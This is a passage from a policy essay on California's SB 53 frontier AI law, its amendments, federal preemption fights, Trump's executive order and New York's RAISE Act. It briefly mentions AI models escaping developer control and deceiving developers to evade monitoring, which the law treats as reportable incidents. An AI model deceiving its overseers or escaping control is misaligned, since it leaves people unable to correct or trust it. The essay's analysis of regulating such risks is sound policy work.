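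The bill became stricter for a few weeks. Before a hearing on 16 July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) set out further amendments that Wiener had accepted. From 2030, an independent auditor would check every year whether each large developer had followed its own protocol, and whether the protocol was clear enough to determine compliance. The committee compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. It delayed the audits because there might not yet be enough qualified auditors, and it hoped that a fixed date would encourage more firms to start auditing. The amendments also set fines, from $10,000 for an unknowing breach that endangered nobody to $10 million for a company that knowingly put lives at risk more than once.

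By 5 September Wiener had removed much of this, including the audits and the protection for contractors. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million. Developers would send the state a confidential summary of the risks from using their models internally, instead of publishing their assessments. The revenue threshold for the main duties rose from $100 million to $500 million, and the attorney general lost the power to redefine which companies the law covers. In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) said the cuts were meant "to address opposition concerns". Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

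The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate accepted the changes 29 to 8 the next day, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. No senator had voted against the whistleblower version in May, but eight voted against the version that required disclosure, even after the cuts to the bill.

### What the law requires

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A *large* frontier developer is one that also had more than $500 million in revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year. Most of the important duties apply only to large developers.

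The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
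- escaped the control of its developer or user

Information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form does not count, and neither does a fall in a company's share price.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", the law's name for a safety framework. It must cover ten topics, including the thresholds the company uses to identify dangerous capabilities, its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. The law sets no minimum standard for any of these, so a company with modest precautions can comply by describing them.

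A company that breaks its own framework violates SB 53. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company can therefore weaken its framework, but it must do so publicly, which is close to what Ball wanted in 2024.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. A smaller developer has to give only basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card with all this is enough. Developers can redact trade secrets and sensitive security information, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five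 years.

This rule might not have covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google called a preview. Even if the model used enough computing power to qualify, Google could have claimed the law's exemption for access that a developer gives outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate a model. That claim would have been weak, because Google was offering the model to the general public as its most capable.

A large developer must summarize any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models and send the summary to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request.

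**Incident reports.** A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The public can also file reports. From 2027, the office must give the legislature and the governor an annual summary that does not identify the companies.

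The final version of SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. SB 1047 and the July version of SB 53 both covered any theft of a model's weights, but the final law covers a theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. This is strange for an early warning system, since the state would most want to know about stolen weights before anyone used them. The only incident that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The developer must report this if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. This could cover Kokotajlo's worry that a model would learn to hide its lies, but only if the developer catches it.

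**Whistleblower channels.** SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing or silencing certain safety employees who report a violation of the law, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. A large developer must also let these employees report anonymously within the company and update them every month on its investigation. It must share the reports with its directors and officers every quarter. If an employee shows in court that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

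SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. The September amendments added an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for breaches of the disclosure rules, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The penalty clause mentions only large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that failed to publish its report or disclose an incident would face no fine under it. For a large developer, $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. SB 1047's penalties could have been ten times as large or more, but only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat, which SB 53 does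 not require.

The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) relayed an estimate that California's Department of Justice would need eight more staff and about $2 million a year beyond its existing budget to enforce the bill. The estimate seems to describe the earlier version, in which the attorney general would also have received the incident reports.

### The four measures of 2024

The July version of SB 53 came much closer to Ball and Kokotajlo's list than the law that Newsom signed.

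| 2024 proposal | SB 53 as amended in July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Announce a major new capability when first observed | Tell the attorney general when a model first crosses the developer's own threshold | No notice; summary of risk assessments by the day of release |
| Publish a model spec | Not required | Not required |
| Publish safety cases | Explain the decision to release a model and why the evidence supports the conclusions | Summarise the risk assessments and their results |
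| Protect whistleblowers as SB 1047 would have | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical incidents |

#### New capabilities

The law does not require a developer to tell the public about a dangerous capability before release, because the transparency report can come out on the same day as the model. If a company discovers during training that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, it does not have to tell the public while the model remains unreleased. The confidential summaries might not reveal the capability either, because they cover risks from the company's own use of the model, and the main danger is misuse by people outside the company.

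The July amendments would have closed much of this gap. They added a fifth kind of critical safety incident, which was "attaining a dangerous capability or catastrophic risk threshold" for the first time, as defined in the developer's own protocol. The developer would have had 15 days to tell the attorney general, who would have published an annual summary without naming companies. This closely resembles the 2024 measure, which also used developers' own thresholds and allowed anonymity. It would have informed the public more slowly, but it set a reporting deadline, which Ball and Kokotajlo's proposal did not. The September amendments removed the provision and limited several kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm.

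#### Model specs

Neither the July amendments nor the final law required a model spec. A transparency report must state a model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them, but those are rules for the user. A developer can comply without revealing what goals it tries to instil in a model or whose instructions the model should put first. SB 53 therefore does not address the hidden instructions that worried Kokotajlo.

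#### Safety cases

A developer has to summarise its tests, but it does not have to argue from the results that the model is safe enough to release. Its framework must describe how it reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding to release a model, but a reader would not learn from this procedure why the company thought a particular model had passed.

The July version of the bill came close to requiring a safety case. A large developer would have had to publish its reasons for releasing each model, how it reached the decision, the limitations of the assessments it relied on, and why its evidence supported its conclusions. An outside expert could have used such a document to find weak steps in the argument, which is what Ball and Kokotajlo wanted safety cases for. The final law requires only summaries of the assessments and their results. It encourages further disclosure but doesn't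 mandate it.

#### Whistleblowers

SB 53 adopts the 2024 proposal's whistleblower protections more fully than its other measures. Many of the provisions were in SB 1047, including the anonymous channel, the monthly updates and the quarterly reports to directors. SB 53 also solves a problem in the proposal, which named no legal duty that would let employees hold a company to its own promises. Under SB 53, a large developer that ignores its framework breaks the law, so an employee who reports this is reporting a violation.

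SB 53's whistleblower protections cover far fewer people than SB 1047's. They apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another department who notices a danger may not qualify. Contractors are excluded, and the committee pointed out that this leaves the outside testers whom companies hire to attack their models unprotected. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

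"Illusion" is fair for contractors but too strong for employees. California's general whistleblower law already protects employees who report violations of the law, and SB 53 leaves that protection in place. So the engineer in another department could still safely report to the authorities that the company had broken its framework. She would not be protected if she reported a danger that broke no rule, the case that Kokotajlo and others from OpenAI cared about most. SB 53 also does not protect anyone who goes to the press. A company could still ask departing staff not to criticise it in public, as long as the agreement did not stop them from going to the authorities.

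The law also supplies the deadlines, penalties, coverage rules and incident reports that the 2024 proposal lacked.

### What Wiener gave up

SB 1047 would have made developers take precautions, while SB 53 mostly makes them describe the precautions they have chosen. Wiener dropped the most disputed parts of SB 1047 before he added disclosure requirements to SB 53. Those parts would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe, build the ability to shut a model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk. He also left out a requirement that operators of large computing clusters check whether customers meant to train a powerful model, and a state Board of Frontier Models that would have issued guidance and updated the bill's coverage.

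As late as July, SB 53 would have required developers to disclose whether they could promptly shut down the copies of a model under their control, though not to have that ability. The September text removed the disclosure requirement. The only remnant of reasonable care is a sentence in the law's introductory findings, which states that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" but creates no duty. The law does leave existing legal remedies intact, including lawsuits for negligence.

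Newsom has since returned to some of the provisions Wiener dropped. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors stationed inside companies, kill switches and wider incident reporting, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026).

### Who supported it

Ball viewed SB 53 much more favourably than SB 1047. Writing in Hyperdimensional in August 2025, he credited its drafters with respect for technical reality and some legislative restraint. The bill still included the 2030 audits then, so he was praising a stricter text than the one Newsom signed. Martin Casado's favourable reaction is weaker evidence of support for the bill, because it concerned only whistleblower protection, the least disputed part.

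Ball's change of tone is consistent with his objections to SB 1047, since SB 53 creates no standard of care and does not require developers to guarantee against misuse. SB 53 only partly meets his preference for federal rules, but it does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting in place of the state's. It also stops cities and counties from passing their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers.

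Safety groups backed SB 53 even though it was much weaker than SB 1047, the bill they had lost. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both bills, and the Secure AI Project joined them in sponsoring SB 53. Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, the Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research, several unions and the University of California registered their support. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the September cuts, so being on its list of supporters does not prove that a group approved of the final text.

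Anthropic, which had been hesitant about SB 1047, urged the legislature to pass SB 53. In a letter that the committee reproduced, the company praised the bill for using disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". Anthropic would have preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one. It also repeated its argument that without a legal duty companies might disclose less, and added that competition could push them to do so.

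The trade associations still opposed SB 53. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association welcomed Wiener's changes but opposed the bill unless he amended it further. The committee's list of supporters and opponents does not include OpenAI, Google or Meta under their own names, though all three had objected to SB 1047.

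The associations mainly argued that the bill focused on the size of the developer instead of the risk of the model. They cited DeepSeek, which had built a highly capable model with far fewer resources, and wanted the bill to cover all frontier models that posed a catastrophic risk. This is a reasonable criticism, and Newsom had made a similar one in his 2024 veto. But it is in tension with their other requests, which were for lighter duties. They objected to the quarterly summaries, the separate whistleblower rules and the need to justify redactions, and they wanted companies to have 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. They also called the maximum penalty of $1 million excessive for "a possible paperwork error", though the law ties the amount to the severity of the violation.

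The associations' warning about security was stronger. A state office that collects summaries of the most serious risks at every large AI company is an attractive target for hackers. The law tells the office to allow access only to people who need the information, but they thought the office would need "ironclad safeguards".

Judging by the committee's list, the September concessions did not win over the organised opposition. They may have made it easier for Newsom to sign the bill or for Anthropic to support it, but neither the committee's analysis nor Anthropic's letter shows that any particular cut was necessary.

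### Evidence of influence

The California Report has by far the best claim to have shaped SB 53. The law's findings cite it by name, and Wiener presented the July expansion as a response to it. The sponsors wrote that it "forms the foundation for SB 53" and matched its recommendations to particular clauses. They traced the clause about the reasons for releasing a model, the closest the bill ever came to requiring a safety case, to the report's sentence on safety cases. However, Wiener dropped the outside audits that the committee had based on the report, and the law uses revenue to decide which developers have the main duties, although the report had cautioned against thresholds based on general facts about a developer.

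The bill's other main source is companies' own practices. According to its findings, major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but the law is needed because not all of them report consistently. Anthropic influenced at least one number, the $100 million revenue threshold. When the committee added the threshold in July, it noted that Anthropic had recently mentioned that figure in its own transparency proposal. The committee also listed SB 1047 and the European Union's AI Act among the bill's inspirations.

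The September analysis mentions neither Ball nor the TIME article. It cites Kokotajlo only for "AI 2027", in a footnote about when AGI might arrive. His organisation's support for SB 53 shows that he wanted it to pass, but isn't evidence that he helped write it.

The similarities between the article and the bill have simpler explanations than borrowing. The whistleblower sections resemble each other because both come from SB 1047. The July rule on new capabilities resembles the article's first measure, but the committee explained it by pointing to recent safety reports from Google and OpenAI, which described how close the companies' models had come to their own thresholds. Anyone who had read those reports could have had the same idea. The model spec, the most distinctive item on the 2024 list, is missing from both the July amendments and the final law. If Wiener's office had been working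 from the article, it would probably have at least considered requiring one.

The article could still have influenced SB 53 in ways that a bill analysis wouldn't record. It showed a year in advance that a prominent critic of SB 1047 would accept mandatory disclosure and whistleblower protection, which may have encouraged Wiener to try a narrower bill. But Ball had said much the same on Lawfare's podcast before the article came out, and Newsom's veto message had also left room for such a bill, so Wiener had enough reason to try again even without the article.

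## Trading disclosure for a pause on state laws

Four months before Newsom signed SB 53, the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing laws like it for ten years. The Senate rejected the ban, partly because Congress had no rules of its own to replace the states'. On 2 October 2025, three days after the signing, Ball published a draft bill that would require the largest developers to disclose more. In exchange, it would bar states from regulating developers on four subjects for three years.

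### The ten-year ban

The House put the ban into President Trump's tax and spending bill in May 2025. The ban would have stopped state and local governments from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models and systems, as quoted by the Carnegie Endowment. It exempted laws that did not single out AI and laws meant to speed its adoption. California could not have enforced SB 53 until 2035.

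Republicans planned to pass the bill through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate but excludes provisions with little connection to the budget. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition for federal money. To get a share of a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, a state would have had to observe a "temporary pause" (Insurance Journal, 2025). Legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors still objected, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*.

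Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, feared that the pause would block state laws protecting children online and consumers' privacy. She and Cruz agreed to cut the pause to five years and exempt some of those laws, but she abandoned the deal in less than a day. She told the Senate, "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," as quoted in IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. She pointed out that states had passed the kinds of laws that Congress had not.

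On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the ban, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. The count exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz voted against his own proposal after the deal collapsed. The Center for American Progress (2025) noted that he promised to bring it back and included it in a legislative framework that September.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called the ban "far too blunt an instrument" in an op-ed described in the news report *In 10 years, all bets are off*. He sympathised with companies that feared inconsistent state laws, but wanted Congress and the White House to create a federal transparency standard for frontier developers instead. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, said the vote would let the parties work together on a national framework, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate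 Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

There was also precedent for some kind of exchange. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) looked at cases such as aviation, car emissions and food labels, and found that when Congress overrides state laws on a new technology, it normally replaces them with a federal rule. They added that under a Supreme Court ruling, Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private actors there. A deal is most likely when companies fear many state rules more than a single federal one. Fu and Phillips-Robins thought transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection were natural starting points for Congress.

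One of their cases is a Vermont law, passed in 2014, that required labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a federal law that barred such state rules and replaced them with a far weaker standard. Experts broadly agreed that the food posed no extra risk, so consumers probably lost little. There is no such agreement about frontier AI, so a weak federal disclosure law could do the public more harm.

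### What Ball offered

Ball had sought preemption since 2024, when he offered less in return. He helped write a model bill that year, and its highlights, published in From the New World, include no disclosure requirement. He also co-wrote an article calling for Congress to preempt all state-level AI regulation, according to the legal research institute LawAI. In 2025, the institute complained that Ball and other thoughtful critics accepted the need for targeted rules on catastrophic risk but opposed each bill that contained them. Ball's new draft partly answers that complaint because he wrote such rules into it himself.

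Ball's draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, would require a developer to publish a safety framework if it and its affiliates had spent at least $1 billion on frontier AI research over the previous 36 months. The sample law he wrote with Ramakrishnan three months earlier set the same figure for a single year, so the new threshold is about a third as high, at an average of about $333 million a year.

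The draft would require a developer to describe its capability thresholds, its tests and their limits, and the conditions under which it would stop training a model or withdraw it from use. The developer would also have to name the people responsible and explain how far outsiders could reproduce its results. Like SB 53, the draft sets no minimum standard for the precautions themselves.

Ball's draft requires less than California's SB 53 in two ways. It does not require a report on each new model, so a developer could publish its framework and keep its test results private. It also does not expressly require the developer to follow the framework, while SB 53 does. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, might treat a broken public promise as deceptive under its existing powers, but the developer could contest that.

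The FTC would enforce the disclosure duties through civil penalties and court orders. It could also write rules on matters such as how to count a service's users. Ball proposed giving the FTC this power even though he had warned during the fight over SB 1047 that regulators look for things to regulate. He tried to limit it by requiring the rules to be narrowly tailored and barring them from requiring disclosure of trade secrets.

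The 2025 draft contains little about liability. Ball's 2024 model bill would have presumed that the person who misused a model was responsible for the harm, unless that person showed that the model was at fault. The 2025 draft drops this presumption. Under it, courts should consider how the developer distributed the model and who controlled it when the harm occurred, but neither fact settles the case. Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that he had changed his mind about the common law, the body of rules that judges develop case by case, and now expected it to serve the public well for at least a few years.

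### Who would have to publish what

Under a separate threshold, a developer would have to publish a model spec if it averaged at least 25 million monthly users in the United States over a year and minors might foreseeably use its products. Ball expected a few large companies that do frontier research and also run a popular chatbot to meet both this threshold and the spending threshold.

Safe Superintelligence would probably have to publish only a framework, and Character.AI only a spec. A laboratory that sells mainly to businesses might not have to publish a spec, because the draft counts people who log in or send a request to the developer's own system. Someone who uses the same model inside another company's app might not count, and people who download an open model and run it on their own computers would not.

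Any developer, large or small, of a language model designed mainly for children would also have to publish a spec. The draft treats anyone who fine-tunes an existing model as the developer of the new version, so a start-up that fine-tuned an open model for a talking toy would need a spec even if it had only a thousand customers. The requirement is hard to reconcile with the draft's opening findings, in which Ball wrote that transparency rules should apply only to the largest developers. But it may still be right, since parents have as much reason to ask how a toy behaves as how a famous chatbot does.

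### What remained of the 2024 article

The model spec, which California had left out of SB 53, is the clearest link between the draft and the TIME article. Ball listed its contents, which the article had not specified: the model's goals, the rules that no user can override, its default behaviour on sensitive subjects, and how the developer uses the document in training. A developer would have to keep every earlier version online and explain each substantive change. An annex would cover the protection of minors, including evidence from tests.

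The spec would also have to state whose instructions take priority when the developer, a business customer and the user want different things. Kokotajlo had complained that companies could hide this information. A developer could redact parts of a spec to protect trade secrets or security, but it would have to justify the redaction and keep the full text for five years.

The draft keeps a weaker form of the first measure in the 2024 article, announcing a new capability. Its list of "critical safety incidents" includes the first time a model reaches a dangerous capability threshold in the developer's own framework. Wiener had removed nearly the same item from SB 53 a month earlier. The list also restores the theft of unreleased weights, whether or not anyone has yet been harmed.

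But the draft only requires the framework to contain "external-reporting commitments" with time limits for these incidents. The developer chooses the limits and does not have to report to any particular agency. If a laboratory finds that its unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon, and its framework commits it to notifying the government within 90 days, it may wait 90 days. This is better than the 2024 article, which set no deadline, but worse than the 15 days in the July version of SB 53.

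A framework must state the criteria a model has to meet before the developer goes ahead, but the developer does not have to publish a safety case, meaning an argument that a particular model meets those criteria.

Ball's draft also has no section on whistleblowers, although in 2024 he had called protecting them essential as a substitute for government audits. The draft does not require audits, so that argument applies to it. Grassley's bill was already before Congress and would have provided that protection, but Ball did not make the pause on state laws depend on its passing.

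Kokotajlo did not co-write the draft, so it should not count as a joint proposal. Ball did not trace it to the TIME article either. He wrote in Hyperdimensional that the framework requirement built on California's new law. He credited the AI researcher Nathan Lambert with seeing the spec's potential in policy, and based the requirement to publish a spec on a Trump executive order against "woke AI" in government, which Ball had helped draft.

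### What the pause would do to SB 53

In exchange for these disclosures, no state could "adopt or enforce" a law that imposed new obligations on developers in four areas: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, mental health and "disclosure mandates". The ban would cover only obligations on how developers build, test or release models. States could still regulate the businesses and professionals that use AI, and apply general laws, such as those on fraud, privacy and civil rights.

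SB 53 is mainly a disclosure mandate. The federal bar might not apply to it if "new" obligations meant only those imposed after the federal law passed. Ball's summary fits that reading, since it refers to laws that states may not enact. But the draft also bars states from enforcing such laws. A reply in the comments on Hyperdimensional, evidently by Ball, defended a single federal rule, arguing that "a variety of conflicting state transparency mandates would be suboptimal". The table is based on the assumption that the bar would apply to existing laws.

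| Duty in SB 53 | Could California still enforce it? | What Ball's draft puts in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | No | A similar duty, above the spending threshold |
| Follow the framework | Probably not, with no framework required by state law | No express duty |
| Publish risk assessments with each new model | No | Nothing |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Probably not | A schedule, set by the developer, for publishing general assessments |
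| Report critical safety incidents | Unclear | Reporting commitments that the developer writes |
| Protect whistleblowers | Probably yes | Nothing |

The whistleblower section would survive because it does not require companies to disclose anything. It would be weaker, though, because an employee who reported that her company had ignored its framework might no longer be reporting a breach of state law.

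The bar would also exempt every AI developer from state disclosure rules, including developers below Ball's thresholds, to whom the federal duties would not apply. For example, a company that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and spent $900 million on research over three years would not have to produce a framework for either California or the federal government.

Catastrophic risk is not one of the four subjects the bar covers. Read literally, the bar would stop a state from making a developer publish its plans for shutting a model down, but it might still let the state require the developer to build in a way to do so, as SB 1047 would have done. Ball probably did not intend this gap, since he wrote that states should not be able to make developers change their systems just to serve local customers, but it might have made safety advocates like the draft more.

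The pause would end automatically after three years, while the federal disclosure duties would continue. California could then enforce SB 53 again unless Congress extended the pause.

### Whether the price was right

Ball argued that even if state laws never contradicted each other, their sheer number would distract developers and hold the technology back. Because most frontier developers already wrote safety frameworks, he considered the disclosures "as modest a cost to bear" as the industry could hope for in return for three years' relief from state laws. He admitted that the main weakness of his plan was that preemption works best where people agree on the right rules, and they did not agree on the rules for AI.

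The urgency of the problem depends on whether one counts proposals or enacted laws. Adam Thierer, writing for the free-market think tank R Street (2025), cited more than 1,100 AI-related proposals that year, but most proposals never become law. Fu and Phillips-Robins counted 107 state AI laws passed in 2024, most of them narrow, such as bans on faked sexual images. Only Colorado had passed a sweeping law that put heavy duties on developers. The three states then considering rules for frontier models were considering largely similar disclosures, so the case for overriding state laws was weakest for frontier models, where Ball had the most to offer in exchange.

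Thierer preferred to secure the pause first. He accepted that Congress could also deal with model safety and transparency, but warned that trying to settle everything at once might overload a short-term compromise and leave no federal law. That risk did not depend on how much disclosure would cost companies. The July vote is evidence against him, because Cruz's proposed pause had no federal rules attached and failed even after he halved its length.

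Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who also supports preemption, argued in Reason that state experiments are useful while they stay inside the state, but "once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment". A developer releases the same model everywhere, so one state's rule on how to build it can affect all the others. Disclosure rules affect other states much less. If California makes a company publish a document, people in Texas can read it too, but the model does not change.

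In November 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued that California's SB 53 was a good first step for a state but would be "woefully inadequate" as a federal standard. ARI said a company could comply by writing that it did essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it thought them unimportant. It also objected that nobody would routinely check whether companies kept their promises, and that the law would not require a company to act even if it found that a model already in use posed a catastrophic risk.

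Those objections apply to disclosure in general, including Ball's draft. ARI's argument about updating the law is more relevant to the trade. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can correct a mistake quickly, while Congress may need years even when its members agree. A weak law is therefore more dangerous at the federal level, especially if it also stops states from trying something stronger. ARI wanted a federal agency with the power to change which companies and incidents the law covers. Ball's draft lets the FTC clarify some terms but gives it no clear power to change the thresholds.

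SB 53's author, Wiener, disagreed with ARI. He said in February 2026 that his law would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

In *AI Federalism* (2025), legal researcher Charlie Bullock argued that the state laws Congress removes in such a bargain should match the federal rules it adopts, in some cases almost one for one. If Congress required transparency and protected whistleblowers, for example, it could override the matching sections of SB 53 and leave other state laws alone. When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, it barred state rules on "rates, routes, or services", but states went on licensing pilots and deciding where airports could go.

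Bullock also thought nobody could divide authority over a young technology correctly in advance. American homes first got electricity in the 1880s, when cities did most of the regulating. States began to take over in 1907, and Congress gave a federal agency control of interstate sales in 1935, after courts struck down state rules. A legislator in 1890 could not have predicted that division. Bullock therefore wanted preemption to be narrow, temporary and based on experience with actual state laws.

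He judged that Ball had struck "approximately the correct balance" by these standards, though he took no position on whether the trade was good policy. He thought the mental health category was much too broad and would block harmless or useful state laws. He also suggested two years instead of three, noting that ChatGPT had not yet come out three years earlier.

Bullock's assessment was generous, since on a one-for-one test only the disclosure category has a full federal counterpart in the draft. The annex on minors touches on mental health, but states would lose the power to regulate developers over discriminatory or price-setting algorithms without getting a federal rule on either. Bullock acknowledged that Congress may deliberately leave a subject unregulated, as it did with air fares. Ball gave a different reason for the pause: the country did not yet know what it wanted.

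Bullock also described the draft's disclosure rules as slightly stronger than the states'. This is true of the rules on model specs and the contents of frameworks, but not of those on reports about new models or the duty to follow a framework.

### The defence bill and the executive order

Supporters of preemption did not take up Ball's offer that autumn. On 18 November 2025 Trump called for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". Within days, his AI adviser David Sacks and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, were trying to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. They hoped to stop rules emerging in New York and California, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025).

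The sponsors had still not published a text when Bullock wrote on 24 November, so nobody outside the talks could judge what they were offering in return. He expected the attempt to fail. Outside reconciliation, a bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Republicans were seven short. More than 290 state lawmakers wrote to Congress to oppose the plan, as did faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers, according to ARI's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*.

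On 2 December Scalise conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption but said Republicans were looking for another, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* suggested this defeat might be a bigger blow to the industry than the July vote.

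Trump then acted without Congress. A draft order that leaked in November had called SB 53 a "complex and burdensome disclosure and reporting law" based on speculation about catastrophic risk, as quoted in *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*. The order he signed on 11 December, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), does not mention SB 53 and singles out only one state law, Colorado's on algorithmic discrimination.

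An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one relies on lawsuits and withholding federal funds. The order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list "onerous" ones, and states with listed laws would lose access to some federal broadband funds. The list had to include any law that made developers disclose information in a way that violated the First Amendment. The final order does not name SB 53, but the law could be listed if officials accepted the argument that its disclosure rules do this.

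The order also gives the Federal Communications Commission 90 days after Commerce publishes its list to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. This resembles Ball's trade, but the order does not specify what companies would have to disclose or require the commission to adopt a standard.

Trump also told his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety, data centres or the states' own use of AI. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025), noted that the leaked draft of the order had not exempted child safety. On child safety, the president's instructions left states more room than Ball's proposal, whose mental health category could have stopped a state from requiring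 developers to train chatbots to respond safely when a teenager talks about self-harm.

Gibson Dunn expected the Justice Department's lawsuits to fail, but advised companies to watch whether the suits made states more cautious. The department created its task force in January 2026, according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026). States were regulating AI more by June, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). That month, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) concluded that preemption would need a bipartisan compromise. A Republican and a Democrat in the House had just published a draft compromise that would pause state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

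## New York, Illinois and the bills before Congress

Within nine months of SB 53's signing, New York had a similar law and Illinois's legislature had passed another. By July 2026 much of SB 53's content was in a federal bill with sponsors from both parties. These bills and laws go further than California's mainly by having outsiders check what companies do and publish. Two of Ball and Kokotajlo's four measures, the model spec and the public notice of a new capability, are not in any of the later texts.

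### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act before California passed SB 53, and the first version was much stricter. While the bill awaited the governor's decision, the news site AllMind reported that developers that spent more than $100 million on computing power would have to publish safety protocols and disclose notable safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill also barred models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage, and penalties could reach $30 million. This was closer to SB 1047 than to anything Ball had accepted, because the state could forbid a release instead of only asking the company to describe its precautions.

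Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and its final form is much closer to California's law. The Carnegie Endowment wrote that it "harmonizes directly with existing rules". Both laws require developers to publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents to state officials. In *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy association IAPP, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan put the liability caps in the state frontier laws at $1 million to $3 million, so New York's maximum penalty is at most a tenth of what its legislature first approved.

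The industry had campaigned hard against the bill. Leading the Future, a political fund of more than $100 million with backers including OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz, planned to spend millions opposing Alex Bores, the Assembly member who sponsored it. The planned spending shows how much some companies disliked the bill, but not that their money changed it. California's law is a simpler explanation for the final text, since a governor who wanted a frontier law could copy one that developers already had to obey.

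Supporters of federal preemption commonly warned that states would adopt conflicting rules. That argument weakened when the second state to regulate frontier developers chose nearly the same rules as the first.

New York's Department of Financial Services can write some rules under the state's act, a power that California lacks, according to Bullock (2026) in *Congress Should Do Something*. In theory, the department could use those rules to require more than a few vague pages from companies. Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could supervise Californian software companies as closely as the federal Commerce Department could.

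### Illinois and outside audits

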